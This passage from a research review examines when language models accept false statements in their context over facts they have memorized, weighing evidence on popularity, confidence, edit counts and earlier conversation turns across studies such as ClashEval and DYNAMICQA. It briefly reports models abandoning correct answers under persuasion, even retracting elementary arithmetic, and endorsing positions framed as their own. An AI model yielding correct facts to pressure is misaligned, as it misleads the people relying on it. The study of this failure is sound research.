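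Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite with T5, which accepted famous replacements more readily than obscure ones. The experiments differ in model, type of entity and measure of fame, among other things, but it may be especially relevant that every replacement in the newer experiment was itself a capital. A model trained on many statements that Beijing is the capital of China may be less likely to accept it as the capital of Poland than to accept Palikir, about which it may have learned almost nothing. Testing famous cities that are not capitals, such as New York, would help to separate the effect of a city's fame from the effect of its being another country's capital.

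The results for countries look much stronger than the correlation of −0.23 that Du and colleagues reported, partly because of averaging. Yu and colleagues sorted their prompts into ten frequency groups and plotted the rate for each. Every group held more than 6,000 prompts, so most random variation between prompts cancelled out, leaving a clean trend. But each group covered only about 25 countries, with the same question repeated for different false capitals, so a few unusual countries could shift a group's rate considerably. The trend across groups is also a poor guide to how well frequency predicts the answer for one country.

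The test also can't distinguish a model that knows the true capital but accepts the false one from a model that never knew the true capital. Yu and colleagues treated the true capital as the memorized answer for every country, and they describe no check in this test that a model could name it without the false sentence in the prompt. A small model can't give the capital of a rarely mentioned territory if it never learned it, and such cases must account for some of the rise in memorized answers with frequency. On Pythia-1.4B, 43% of the replies gave the true capital, 26% gave the false one and 31% gave neither.

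Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the country analysis on a wider range of models, measuring how common each country's name is in general text instead of in the training data. Their counterexamples included Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, which had a correlation of about zero. This fits their suggestion that enough training data can make even rare entities familiar. However, an effect of obscurity is hard to detect with countries in a modern model, because even the least-mentioned country probably appears far more often in its training data than most of the novelists and film directors in PopQA.

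### Turning down one attention head

Yu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that determine which of the two cities it gives. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the word being predicted. They converted each head's output into a score for every word in the vocabulary and compared the scores for the true capital and the false one. They did this on 100 prompts where the model had given the true capital and 100 where it had given the false one.

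One head consistently favoured the true capital. The researchers multiplied part of its output by −0.7, which reversed its contribution, and changed nothing else. Across all prompts, acceptance of the false capital rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only from 43% to 50%.

After the reversal, the frequency of the country and the city no longer made a difference. Strengthening a different head, which favoured the city in the prompt, left the frequency effects largely intact. This suggests that frequency mainly affects how the model recalls the stored answer, and less how it copies the new one. The evidence is limited, though, because memory answers had fallen to 4%, which leaves almost no room for a trend.

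The head mostly promoted words connected with geography and does not seem to be a general switch between memory and context. When the researchers applied the same settings to other kinds of fact, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by", memory answers and contrary answers both became rarer, and more replies were invalid.

### Page views compared with corpus counts

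Counting how often an entity appears in training text is harder than searching for its name. "Buffalo" may be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage about the team may call it only "the team". To address this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) built *LMEnt*, a collection of models and training text. They used hyperlinks and two kinds of language software to label mentions of 7.3 million entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions that refer to them. They then trained 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on the text.

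A language model judged that at least 97% of the passages retrieved using the labels really mentioned the entity. When the researchers searched for exact names, this share fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. It fell to 27% when they ignored capitalization and included alternative names. Counts based on matching names, like those of Du and colleagues, may therefore contain many errors, especially for ambiguous names.

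Gottesman and colleagues compared five predictors of accuracy on PopQA: the subject's page views, the answer's page views, the number of training passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The number of passages mentioning both tracked accuracy best. This was also true for Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, whose training data went far beyond Wikipedia. The researchers present the comparison as accuracy curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to quantify.

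*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) measured how closely a linear function approximates the OLMo models' internal mapping from a subject to its answer. The closeness of this fit had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and answer were mentioned together in the pretraining data, compared with 0.66 for mentions of the subject and 0.59 for mentions of the answer.

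Joint mentions of a subject and answer are a more natural measure of exposure to a fact than the subject's page views. A famous actor's page may get hundreds of thousands of views a month although hardly any text mentions the actor's religion. A study that sorts questions by page views will put a question about that actor's religion in its most popular group, along with facts that the model has read thousands of times. This should make any real effect of a fact's popularity on acceptance harder to detect. Page views remain useful for models whose training text is not public, but a weak result based on them could mean either that familiarity has little effect or that page views measured it badly.

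These comparisons concern recall. Gottesman and colleagues also tested acceptance, but compared it only with joint counts. They took PopQA questions that their 1B model had answered correctly at one or more points in its training and stated a false answer before the question, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Each false answer was of the right type and had occurred with the subject somewhere in the training text. They called two entities weakly associated if they occurred together in 1 to 10 training steps (small batches of text) and strongly associated if they did so in 100 or more.

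The model accepted the false answer most often when the subject and the true answer were weakly associated. The association between the subject and the false answer had a smaller effect. The model more readily accepted false answers that had rarely appeared with the subject, as Yu and colleagues found with rare capitals. This may be because the model has learned that a familiar pair, such as France and Rome, is related in some other way, although familiarity might be expected to make the false answer more plausible.

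The researchers repeated the test on saved copies of the model from different stages of training. After the first 10,000 steps, the model accepted between 58% and 78% of the false answers, depending on the associations. After about one pass through Wikipedia, it was much more resistant where the associations were strong. For weakly associated pairs, acceptance first fell, then partly recovered in the middle of training and fell again at the end. The model also accepted false answers more often for facts on which it had kept switching between right and wrong answers during training. Frequency and a steady record of correct answers are therefore both signs of a firmly stored fact.

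### Limits of the frequency evidence

All of these results are correlations between frequency and behaviour across different facts, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in other ways too. For example, Du and colleagues compared well-known pairs of enemies, such as Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, with pairs of friends, and found that Pythia-6.9B was less susceptible about the enemies with both question forms. This may be because texts about enemies describe the relationship more consistently. But the list of friends includes Mark Twain and Nikola Tesla, who are far less famous as a pair than Potter and Voldemort, so frequency could also explain the difference.

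The wording of the training text may also matter. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts with more than ten joint mentions, the ones their model answered correctly had a somewhat higher share of passages that named both entities instead of using pronouns or descriptions. A count of joint mentions gives "Donald Trump" and "he" the same weight. Frequent exposure also did not always preserve a fact. Between saved copies, the model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than a thousand joint mentions and learned 8% of those with ten or fewer.

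A more basic problem is that frequency affects whether a model has learned a fact at all. Models cannot have learned facts about invented entities, the smaller Pythia models may not have learned many of the rarer capitals, and the test by Gottesman and colleagues required only that at least one saved checkpoint had answered correctly. Much of the evidence could therefore reflect whether a model had learned an answer. The popularity hypothesis is that even among facts a model can already recall, the more frequent ones are harder to displace. To test this, researchers would compare only facts that the same model answers correctly and consistently without context, matched for relation and the plausibility of the false answer.

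Even that comparison would not show that frequency is the cause, because facts that people write about more often may also be more useful for understanding other text, or easier to infer from it. Researchers can settle this only by training models on data where they control how often each fact appears. For existing models, they can at least test whether popularity still predicts acceptance after controlling for the model's confidence in its answer.

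## Popularity compared with model confidence and how often a fact changes

Popularity may predict acceptance of contrary premises only because models tend to be surer of well-known facts. If so, a measure of how sure a model is of its own answer should predict acceptance better than page views do, and popularity should add little to the prediction once that measure is included. How often a fact has changed may also predict acceptance. Training text that gives several answers to one question could leave a model undecided between them, however famous the subject.

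### Answers altered by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured confidence and plausibility on 1,294 questions about drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each question from a page about the subject, and the researchers altered the answer in that page by graded amounts. They multiplied dosages, sports records and figures in the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places in three grades. For example, "Bob Green" became the realistic "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface".

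Six models answered each question with and without the page. The results below cover cases where only one of the two sources was right:

| Model | Memory right: took context's answer | Memory right: kept memory answer | Memory right: neither | Context right: took context's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
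| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one about twice as often as Claude Opus, but the two models accepted true corrections equally often. Opus was therefore better at distinguishing correct text from incorrect text, not just more likely to keep its original answer.

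Wu and colleagues also give Opus a "context bias" of 15.7%. By their definition, this should be close to 31.3%, the rate in the table at which Opus gave up a right answer. For all six models, the reported bias is half the rate in the table, to within rounding. Opus's overall accuracy of 74.3% is likewise the average of 58.5% and 90.1%. The summary figures therefore seem to pool both kinds of case with equal weight, which halves the bias.

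For the three models that provide token probabilities (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3), the researchers measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer given without the page. In all six domains, the models accepted the page's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. The slopes of the fitted lines ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so going from no confidence to full confidence corresponds to a drop in acceptance of 10 to 45 percentage points. Because each line covers a single domain, differences between domains can't explain the pattern.

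Token probability only roughly indicates what a model knows. On dosages, GPT-4o's answers had an average probability of 82%, but 58% of them were right. On sports records, the average probability was 50% and 63% of the answers were right. The answer format may explain some of the gap, since a finishing time takes several tokens and each can be wrong.

Acceptance also fell as the altered answer moved further from the original. This tests plausibility more cleanly than most comparisons, because the question and the rest of the page stayed the same. Without the page, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic. It accepted the original page's figure of 30 mg and an altered figure of 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the page was changed to say 3, 12 or 300 mg. A large change may also conflict with other numbers on the page, so that inconsistency could explain part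 of the effect.

Distance from the original value is also an imperfect measure of implausibility. One published example lists 49.45 seconds as the correct Olympic record for skating 10,000 metres, which would require a speed of about 730 km/h. GPT-4o accepted a time ten times as long, just over eight minutes, which was the least implausible of the options. Errors like this in the reference answers weaken the measured relationship.

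### Choosing an answer by its probability

Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the model's answers with and without the page, keeping the one with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because answers given with the page nearly always had very high probabilities, a second version ranked each probability among answers of the same kind and compared the percentiles. That raised accuracy to 75.4%. Switching at random to the answer without the page, at a rate set so that this answer was wrongly kept equally often, gave only 57.5%.

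If the summary figures are halved as above, the second version cut GPT-4o's acceptance of false answers from 60.8% to about 21%, but raised the rate at which it kept a wrong memory answer from 4% to 17%. For Llama-3, that second rate rose to about 38%. If each avoided error becomes a right answer, the correction helps GPT-4o only if the page is wrong in more than about a quarter of these conflicts. ClashEval meets that condition because it weights the two kinds of conflict equally, but a search engine with good sources might not.

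### Fame and knowledge of the particular fact

ClashEval doesn't measure popularity, so it cannot show whether confidence replaces popularity as a predictor. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) comes closer. It proposes that knowing a particular fact raises a model's stated confidence, which in turn goes with resisting contrary text. Among items with low certainty, the subject's fame had no predictive power (rank correlation −0.005, p = 0.81). These values imply roughly two thousand observations, so the null result is not due to a small sample.

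We should expect this if popularity is a proxy for knowledge of the fact. But low-certainty items probably include fewer famous subjects, and a narrower range of fame makes any correlation harder to detect. Popularity could also still act through confidence, in which case controlling for confidence would hide its effect.

Stated confidence is also an imperfect predictor. Models stated higher confidence about famous entities even where fame predicted nothing, and Gemini gave the top rating of 5 on 91% of items, so its ratings varied too little to be of much use as a predictor. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* therefore recommends combining stated confidence with token probabilities and the rate at which a model gives neither answer.

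### Facts with many edits

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found in *DYNAMICQA* that facts with several competing answers in the training text were harder to displace, although weakly held answers might be expected to give way more easily. They compared 2,500 static facts and 2,495 temporal facts, all from PopQA, and 694 disputable facts. A fact was static if its Wikidata entry had never been edited and temporal if the entry had been edited between two and 23 times. The disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor had changed a word and another had changed it back.

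Each question came with two passages. For static and temporal facts, one was a real snippet from Wikipedia and the other was the same snippet with a similar entity in place of the answer. For disputable facts, each passage contained one of the two contested words. The researchers counted how often a 7-billion-parameter chat model switched to the passage's answer and how often it repeated its own different answer. The last three columns below add the remaining replies, the memorization ratio these counts imply, and the researchers' persuasion score:

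| Model | Facts | Switched to passage's answer | Kept own answer | All other replies | Memorization ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Static | 78.4% | 6.2% | 15.4% | 7.3% | 6.87 |
| Llama-2 | Temporal | 61.0% | 9.4% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 6.59 |
| Llama-2 | Disputable | 63.8% | 9.4% | 26.8% | 12.8% | 5.60 |
| Mistral | Static | 70.5% | 5.4% | 24.0% | 7.2% | 5.86 |
| Mistral | Temporal | 51.6% | 7.0% | 41.4% | 12.0% | 5.63 |
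| Mistral | Disputable | 62.5% | 6.5% | 31.0% | 9.4% | 4.11 |
| Qwen2 | Static | 61.5% | 6.9% | 31.6% | 10.1% | 4.16 |
| Qwen2 | Temporal | 44.8% | 7.5% | 47.7% | 14.4% | 3.96 |
| Qwen2 | Disputable | 59.5% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 11.0% | 3.40 |

All three models switched 17 to 19 percentage points less often on temporal facts than on static ones, but they kept their own answer only 0.6 to 3.2 points more often. Other replies account for most of the difference, including new answers that matched neither source and some answers that agreed with the passage from the start. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be a failure to find the answer in the passage. For example, a snippet about a much-edited fact might mention several people who could each be the answer.

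The models also answered few of the questions correctly without a passage, only 9% to 13% of the static ones and 7% to 10% of the temporal ones. When a model switched answers, its original answer was therefore usually wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model has stored correctly.

For the temporal facts, Marjanović and colleagues correlated three predictors with Llama-2's persuasion scores. The correlation was −0.27 for the number of edits, 0.101 for the subject's popularity and 0.003 for how much the model's answers varied without a passage. Passages about more popular subjects therefore tended to have slightly higher scores, contrary to the popularity hypothesis.

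A regression predicting whether a model switched its answer or kept it gave different results. For Llama-2, an increase of one standard deviation in edits lowered the chance of switching by about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for the answer's popularity and 3 for the subject's. For Mistral, the answer's popularity had a slightly larger effect than edits (6 points against 5). For Qwen2, variety in the answers given with the passage had the largest coefficient, at 8 points, followed by edits at 7. Together, the predictors explained only 12% to 20% of the variation. Augenstein, a co-author, later described changeability as the strongest and most consistent negative indicator across models, which overstates its lead over popularity. Jeripity Venkata found that, of the two, only popularity was a significant predictor in newer models.

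An edit count is also an imperfect measure of change. PopQA's questions cover directors, authors and capitals, which seldom change, so many edits may be corrections or additions. People also edit entries that attract attention, and page views measure attention only roughly. Edit counts could therefore partly reflect familiarity even after the regression controls for page views.

### Does the persuasion score favour static facts?

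Marjanović and colleagues did not use the persuasion score of Du and colleagues, which compares each context with an average over contexts. They sampled ten answers without the passage and ten with it, and grouped answers with the same meaning. If R groups came from the question alone and U groups from the question with the passage, the score is

$$\mathrm{CP}=\frac{1}{R\,U}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{g_r}\,\|\,p_{g_u}\big)$$

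where each p is the average token distribution of one group of answers. Like the earlier score, this one has no direction. It can also be positive when the passage changes nothing. If a model wavers between two answers both before and after reading, the sum still compares each answer with the other.

A divergence can also reward a concentrated starting point. Suppose a passage brings the contrary answer to 90% for two facts, leaving 5% for the memory answer and 5% for all others:

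| | Concentrated start | Spread start |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answer before | 90% | 40% |
| Contrary answer before | 2% | 20% |
| Other answers before | 8% | 40% |
| KL(before ‖ after) | 2.56 | 1.36 |
| KL(after ‖ before) | 3.26 | 1.15 |

The model accepts the contrary answer equally often for both facts, but the score for the concentrated fact is about two to three times as high. If static facts also start out concentrated, as in the left-hand column, they could have higher scores without being easier to shift. The same effect might explain why popular subjects had higher scores.

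However, the data do not fit this explanation well. Marjanović and colleagues found that, before seeing the passage, the model gave the passage's answer a lower probability for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones. By the arithmetic above, that should have raised the scores for temporal facts. The switching rates, which do not use divergence, are also higher for static facts. So the static advantage is not merely a product of the score, and the gap in scores is small, at 4% to 5%.

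Another possible explanation is that the passages about temporal facts named answers that seemed less plausible to the model, which should have made those passages harder to accept, as in ClashEval.

The score still predicts acceptance poorly. All three models switched more often on disputable facts than on temporal ones, even though the disputable facts had lower scores.

The near-zero correlation for answer variety seems to contradict ClashEval, where less confident models accepted contrary information more often. The way variety was measured may explain the discrepancy. The measure is called semantic entropy, but the ordinary entropy of at most ten groups of answers cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, and the reported averages run from 10 to 19. The formula averages the negative logarithms of the answers' raw probabilities, so long or unusual wording raises it even when every answer means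 the same thing. Its weak correlation is therefore limited evidence against confidence as a predictor.

### Trust in the context as a prior

Even a perfect measure of confidence in memory would not settle a conflict, because the right choice also depends on how reliable the context is. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, make this argument formally. They score a system by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, with nothing for declining to answer. If a method follows a fixed rule, its score is a straight line in π, the share of contexts that are right:

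$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S(1)+(1-\pi)\,S(0)$$

In their tests, a plain prompt to Qwen3.5-35B scored 70.5 with right contexts and −63.9 with wrong ones. Astute RAG, a method that begins with the model's own knowledge, scored 40.1 and −8.4. The two methods score equally when about 65% of contexts are right. The plain prompt does better above that share, and Astute RAG does better below it. A system given the share of right contexts, π, could at least use whichever method scores better.

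The size of the disagreement between a model and its context cannot replace this information. AdaCAD, a method from 2025, gives the context more weight the more the model's predictions with and without it diverge. On Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence was higher when the context was wrong. But among wrong contexts, its average was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). When the context was wrong but the model could answer from memory, it answered incorrectly 19.9% of the time with the plain prompt and 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD.

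Pham and Tran's system collects evidence about the model's memory. Before answering, the model writes short factual notes from memory about the question and the supplied facts. It does this six times, five of them with random sampling, on the assumption that remembered facts will recur across the notes while guesses will vary. A small trained network then estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and the system gives the note back to the model with a phrase that matches the estimate, such as "I am confident" or "I believe". The model reports the information in the context and the information from its memory. Finally, a trained selector estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right.

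The user states π, and the selector adjusts the probability of every answer that came from the context:

$$\operatorname{logit}P'=\operatorname{logit}P+\operatorname{logit}\pi-\operatorname{logit}\pi_0$$

The logit is the log-odds, and π₀ is the share of right contexts in training, here 25%. If an answer has a probability of 60%, setting π to 75% raises it to 93%, and setting π to 10% lowers it to 33%. The system gives its most probable answer if that answer's probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise declines.

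The researchers built a test set called GRACE, which keeps a question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. These are the scores for Qwen with π at 25%:

| Context | Plain prompt | Pham and Tran's system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70.5 | 64.3 |
| Key fact missing | 37.3 | 44.1 |
| Key fact replaced by a false one | −63.9 | 17.9 |
| True and false versions together | 46.5 | 55.0 |

Overall, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, against 29.4 and 27.5 for the best existing methods. These results come from the data the researchers used for development, so they are probably optimistic. The learned confidence accounted for a modest part of the gain. Presenting every note as certain lowered the score by 7.1 points with Qwen and 9.3 with Llama, whereas removing the notes lowered it by 21.7 and 14.4.

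The notes matter because models often fail to use knowledge they already have. The plain prompt allowed Qwen to use its own knowledge. Even so, on questions it had answered correctly with no context, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time when the context was wrong. Adding the notes raised this to 67.0%.

Pham and Tran also registered their predictions before testing the system on ClashEval, where 89% of the pages they used were altered. With Qwen, the system scored −22.5, well above the plain prompt's −53.9 and about the same as Astute RAG's −22.2. With Llama, it scored −29.1, ahead of most methods but behind GenRead, which doesn't use the page and reached −9.5 by declining to answer 62% of the questions. The selector was trained on short database facts and was badly overconfident about prose. With Llama, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

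They also reran Wu and colleagues' token-probability correction. It scored −47.7 with Qwen, somewhat better than the plain prompt, but −55.9 with Llama, worse than the plain prompt's −40.2. The correction used Wu and colleagues' own prompts, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. Still, the correction evidently does not help with every model and set-up.

The system did worse where the model's memory was poor. On questions about housing law, Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, and the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for the plain prompt. Raising π to 99% increased the system's score to 8.8. An earlier version had also failed a registered test on Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, because its selector often chose entities that the notes mentioned only in passing.

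Confidence is also misleading when a model is consistently wrong. When asked who supervised the biologist Richard Dawkins's doctorate, a model correctly named Niko Tinbergen in all six runs of one example, but named John Maynard Smith in all six runs of another, and its own signals did not reveal the error. Facts that change over time cause a similar problem because a model may be confident in an answer that used to be right. On questions about who owns or runs an organisation, the system with Qwen scored 16.1 points below the plain prompt when the context was correct, because it sometimes used an outdated memory instead of the context. Pham and Tran recommend setting π higher for such questions.

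## How instructions and earlier answers change the effect of popularity

Pham and Tran's system receives the reliability of the context as a number, but people usually convey it in words, by telling a model to rely on a document or on what it already knows. The model's earlier answers in the conversation may matter too. Jeripity Venkata tested how these instructions and earlier answers change the effect of popularity. He asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash his 450 PopQA questions, always with the same kind of contrary sentence, and varied the text around it.

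### One question in five prompts

One of the questions asks who directed *Supercock*, an obscure film. The correct answer is Gus Trikonis. For the contrary answer, Jeripity Venkata drew another director at random, David Nutter. Each model first answered the question with nothing else in the prompt. If it answered correctly, the later prompts looked like this:

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
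| Sentence alone | The director of Supercock is David Nutter. Who directed Supercock? |
| Reminder | You said "Gus Trikonis". Now: (the same sentence and question) |
| Earlier turn | The question and the model's own reply, "Gus Trikonis", as the start of the conversation, then a new message that says "New source disagrees" and repeats the sentence and question |
| Document only | An instruction to use only the document, then the sentence and question |
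| Own knowledge | An instruction to answer from its own knowledge because the document may contain errors, then the sentence and question |

All 450 questions went through the first two forms, 444 through the third and 100 through the last two. These are the acceptance rates for the first three forms, from the least popular third of the questions to the most popular third:

| Model | Sentence alone | Reminder | Earlier turn |
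|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 98.7% | 98.0% → 91.3% | 95.3% → 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% → 98.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 94.6% → 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% → 97.3% | 96.7% → 98.0% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% → 94.0% | 83.3% → 78.0% | 64.4% → 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% → 72.0% | 82.0% → 52.7% | 84.6% → 53.8% |

When the prompt contained only the contrary sentence, the subject's popularity made almost no difference to how often Claude or GPT-5.5 accepted it. When an earlier turn contained the model's own answer, both models accepted the contrary sentence about 24 percentage points less often for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Xie and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when a supporting passage appeared alongside the contrary one.

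A reminder did not produce this effect in GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but it appears to have produced a weaker version in Claude, which failed to accept 3 of 150 contrary sentences about obscure subjects and 13 of 150 about popular ones. Jeripity Venkata nevertheless concludes that a reminder is not enough to produce the effect in any of these three closed models.

Llama doesn't fit the pattern either. Its slope was steep with the sentence alone, and moving its answer from a reminder to an earlier turn changed little. DeepSeek's rates in the earlier-turn form are low partly because it hedged. It gave neither answer 25.5% of the time and kept its memory answer in only about 21% of cases.

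### What an earlier answer adds

Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that the closed models treat "You said ..." as text from the user, but treat an answer in their own turn as a real commitment. However, the two prompts also differ in wording, because only the earlier-turn prompt includes a statement that a new source disagrees. He did not test the earlier turn without that statement.

Small changes in how a claim is presented can greatly affect whether a model accepts it. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B false claims about the colours of familiar things. The model followed the claim 90% of the time when the prompt said the grass was "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when it called the same claim an unverified rumour. "New source disagrees" is much milder, but it might still make a model less likely to accept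 a claim.

Better-controlled evidence suggests that a visible earlier answer has its own effect. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave each model advice from an invented second model, along with the second model's supposed accuracy. Some prompts showed the model's first answer and others replaced it with "xx".

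When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed that answer 39.2% of the time if it was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their first answers more often when those answers were visible. To check whether Gemma was just copying, the researchers gave it an easy task, picking the even number from a pair, and displayed a wrong first answer as the model's own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its real one.

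Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would have, leaving it underconfident in its first answer by 0.30. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled, and Gemma was overconfident by 0.09 after opposing advice.

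An earlier answer can affect later ones even when the model didn't choose it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn after questions such as "Is chess a sport?" and then asked something else about chess, so the two versions of each conversation differed by exactly one token. In all 22 open models, that token shifted the answers to later questions, usually in a direction that depended on how the model represented the two questions internally. Many of the survey-style questions were matters of opinion, so the shifts may be smaller for well-known facts.

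*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models became substantially more likely to endorse a moral position they had initially rejected if the prompt merely presented it as their own earlier judgement. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata's reminder had a weak effect on GPT-5.5, possibly because it competed with a direct factual claim in the same message.

An earlier answer also gives a model only limited protection against persuasion in a long argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* put models through 20 challenges in one continuous dialogue. The models defended basic claims at first but stopped resisting after the challenger led them into contradictions. In some cases, a model eventually retracted statements of elementary arithmetic.

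### Reading the coefficients as odds

To measure the slope without cutting popularity into three groups, Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression for each model to the earlier-turn results, leaving out replies that gave neither answer. If p is the probability that the model accepts the contrary sentence, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln(\text{page views}+1)$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of acceptance. A negative β means the odds fall as page views rise. The estimates of β were −0.376 for GPT-5.5, −0.383 for DeepSeek, −0.391 for Claude, −0.445 for Llama and −0.503 for Gemini.

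Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the factor that multiplies the odds for each one-unit rise in log page views. For Claude, this factor is e to the power −0.391, or 0.68, so a one-unit rise, which is a 2.7-fold rise in page views, cuts the odds by 32%. A tenfold rise is 2.3 units and multiplies the odds by 0.41.

Suppose Claude accepts 95.3% of contrary sentences about subjects with a certain number of page views, which is odds of about 20 to 1. For subjects with ten times as many views, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, an acceptance rate of 89%. With a hundred times as many, they fall to about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. Each tenfold increase in views divides the odds by about 2.5, but the acceptance rate drops 6 points the first time and 12 the second, because the same proportional change in odds can produce different changes in percentage points.

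Jeripity Venkata does not state which logarithm he used, but the group results suggest it was the natural one. Claude's odds fell about eightfold from the least to the most popular group. With β at −0.391, that drop corresponds to an increase of 5.3 units in log page views, which is a 200-fold difference in page views with natural logarithms and a 200,000-fold difference with base 10. Only the 200-fold difference is believable between typical members of the two groups.

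Gemini's coefficient is the steepest of the five, although its acceptance rate barely changed between the groups. Gemini kept its memory answer so rarely that the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error three times as large as the others. The effect was no longer significant when Jeripity Venkata counted "neither" as a separate outcome (p = 0.094), and he calls it suggestive but not robust.

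He then added the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry as a predictor, because DYNAMICQA had linked edits to resistance. In a regression that pooled all five models, the coefficient was −0.918 for popularity (p < 0.001) and +0.020 for edits (p = 0.89). The popularity coefficient is about 2.3 times its earlier magnitude, which is the ratio that a switch from natural to base-10 logarithms would produce. If that explains the difference, a tenfold rise in page views cuts the odds by about 60%, much as it did in the separate regressions.

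I would not read much into the result for edits, and neither should anyone comparing it with DYNAMICQA.

The count covers every edit to the subject's entry, not just edits to the fact in question. The counts also look odd, because famous subjects would normally attract more editors, yet the average was about 70 edits in every popularity group, and edit counts had a correlation of −0.002 with page views.

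### Why a rate near 100% hides the effect

When given only a contrary sentence, Claude accepted all 150 about obscure subjects and 148 of 150 about popular ones. Acceptance was so close to 100% that even a strong effect of popularity would barely show. Flat results like this therefore cannot confirm that how well a model knows a fact is not the main predictor of acceptance when it sees a single document, although Jeripity Venkata takes them as confirmation.

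The table below applies the eightfold fall in Claude's odds to different starting points:

| Acceptance, obscure subjects | Acceptance, popular subjects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| 99.0% | 92.5% | 6.5 |
| 95.3% | 71.7% | 23.6 |
| 50.0% | 11.1% | 38.9 |
| 10.0% | 1.4% | 8.6 |

In the top row, a model would fail to accept about one contrary sentence in 150 for popular subjects and almost none for obscure ones. Claude's actual counts, two and zero, are consistent with an effect as strong as the one in the earlier-turn form, but also with no effect. GPT-5.5's counts, two and one, fit a strong effect less well but are too small to rule it out.

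Llama was the only model well below the ceiling when given the sentence alone, and its acceptance was 23 points lower for popular subjects than for obscure ones. Popularity may therefore matter in every form of the prompt, and the earlier answer may only lower acceptance enough for the effect to appear. DeepSeek is a partial counterexample, because the reminder lowered its acceptance to about 80% but the difference between obscure and popular subjects was only 5 points.

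A weaker contrary claim would help settle this. Kumaran and colleagues hit the same ceiling, since nearly every hidden answer changed when the adviser was described as very accurate. They therefore looked at advisers with a stated accuracy of 50% to 70%, and found that whether Gemma switched depended strongly on its confidence. It switched half the time at a confidence of 0.77 when the adviser was 50% accurate, and at 0.96 when the adviser was 70% accurate. A popularity test could present the contrary sentences as rumours, or measure answer probabilities, which can shift before the answer changes.

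The ceiling also weakens a check on another explanation for the slope. Without context, the models answered only 39.6% (DeepSeek) to 62.0% (GPT-5.5) of the questions correctly. If most of the wrong answers concerned obscure subjects, the slope could reflect the difference between right and wrong answers instead of differences in popularity among facts the models knew. Jeripity Venkata compared right and wrong answers, and only Llama defended the right ones significantly more. But he made the comparison with the reminder, where the closed models accepted nearly everything, so it provides little evidence about the earlier-turn results. His regressions also do not control for whether the first answer was correct.

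### Told which source to use

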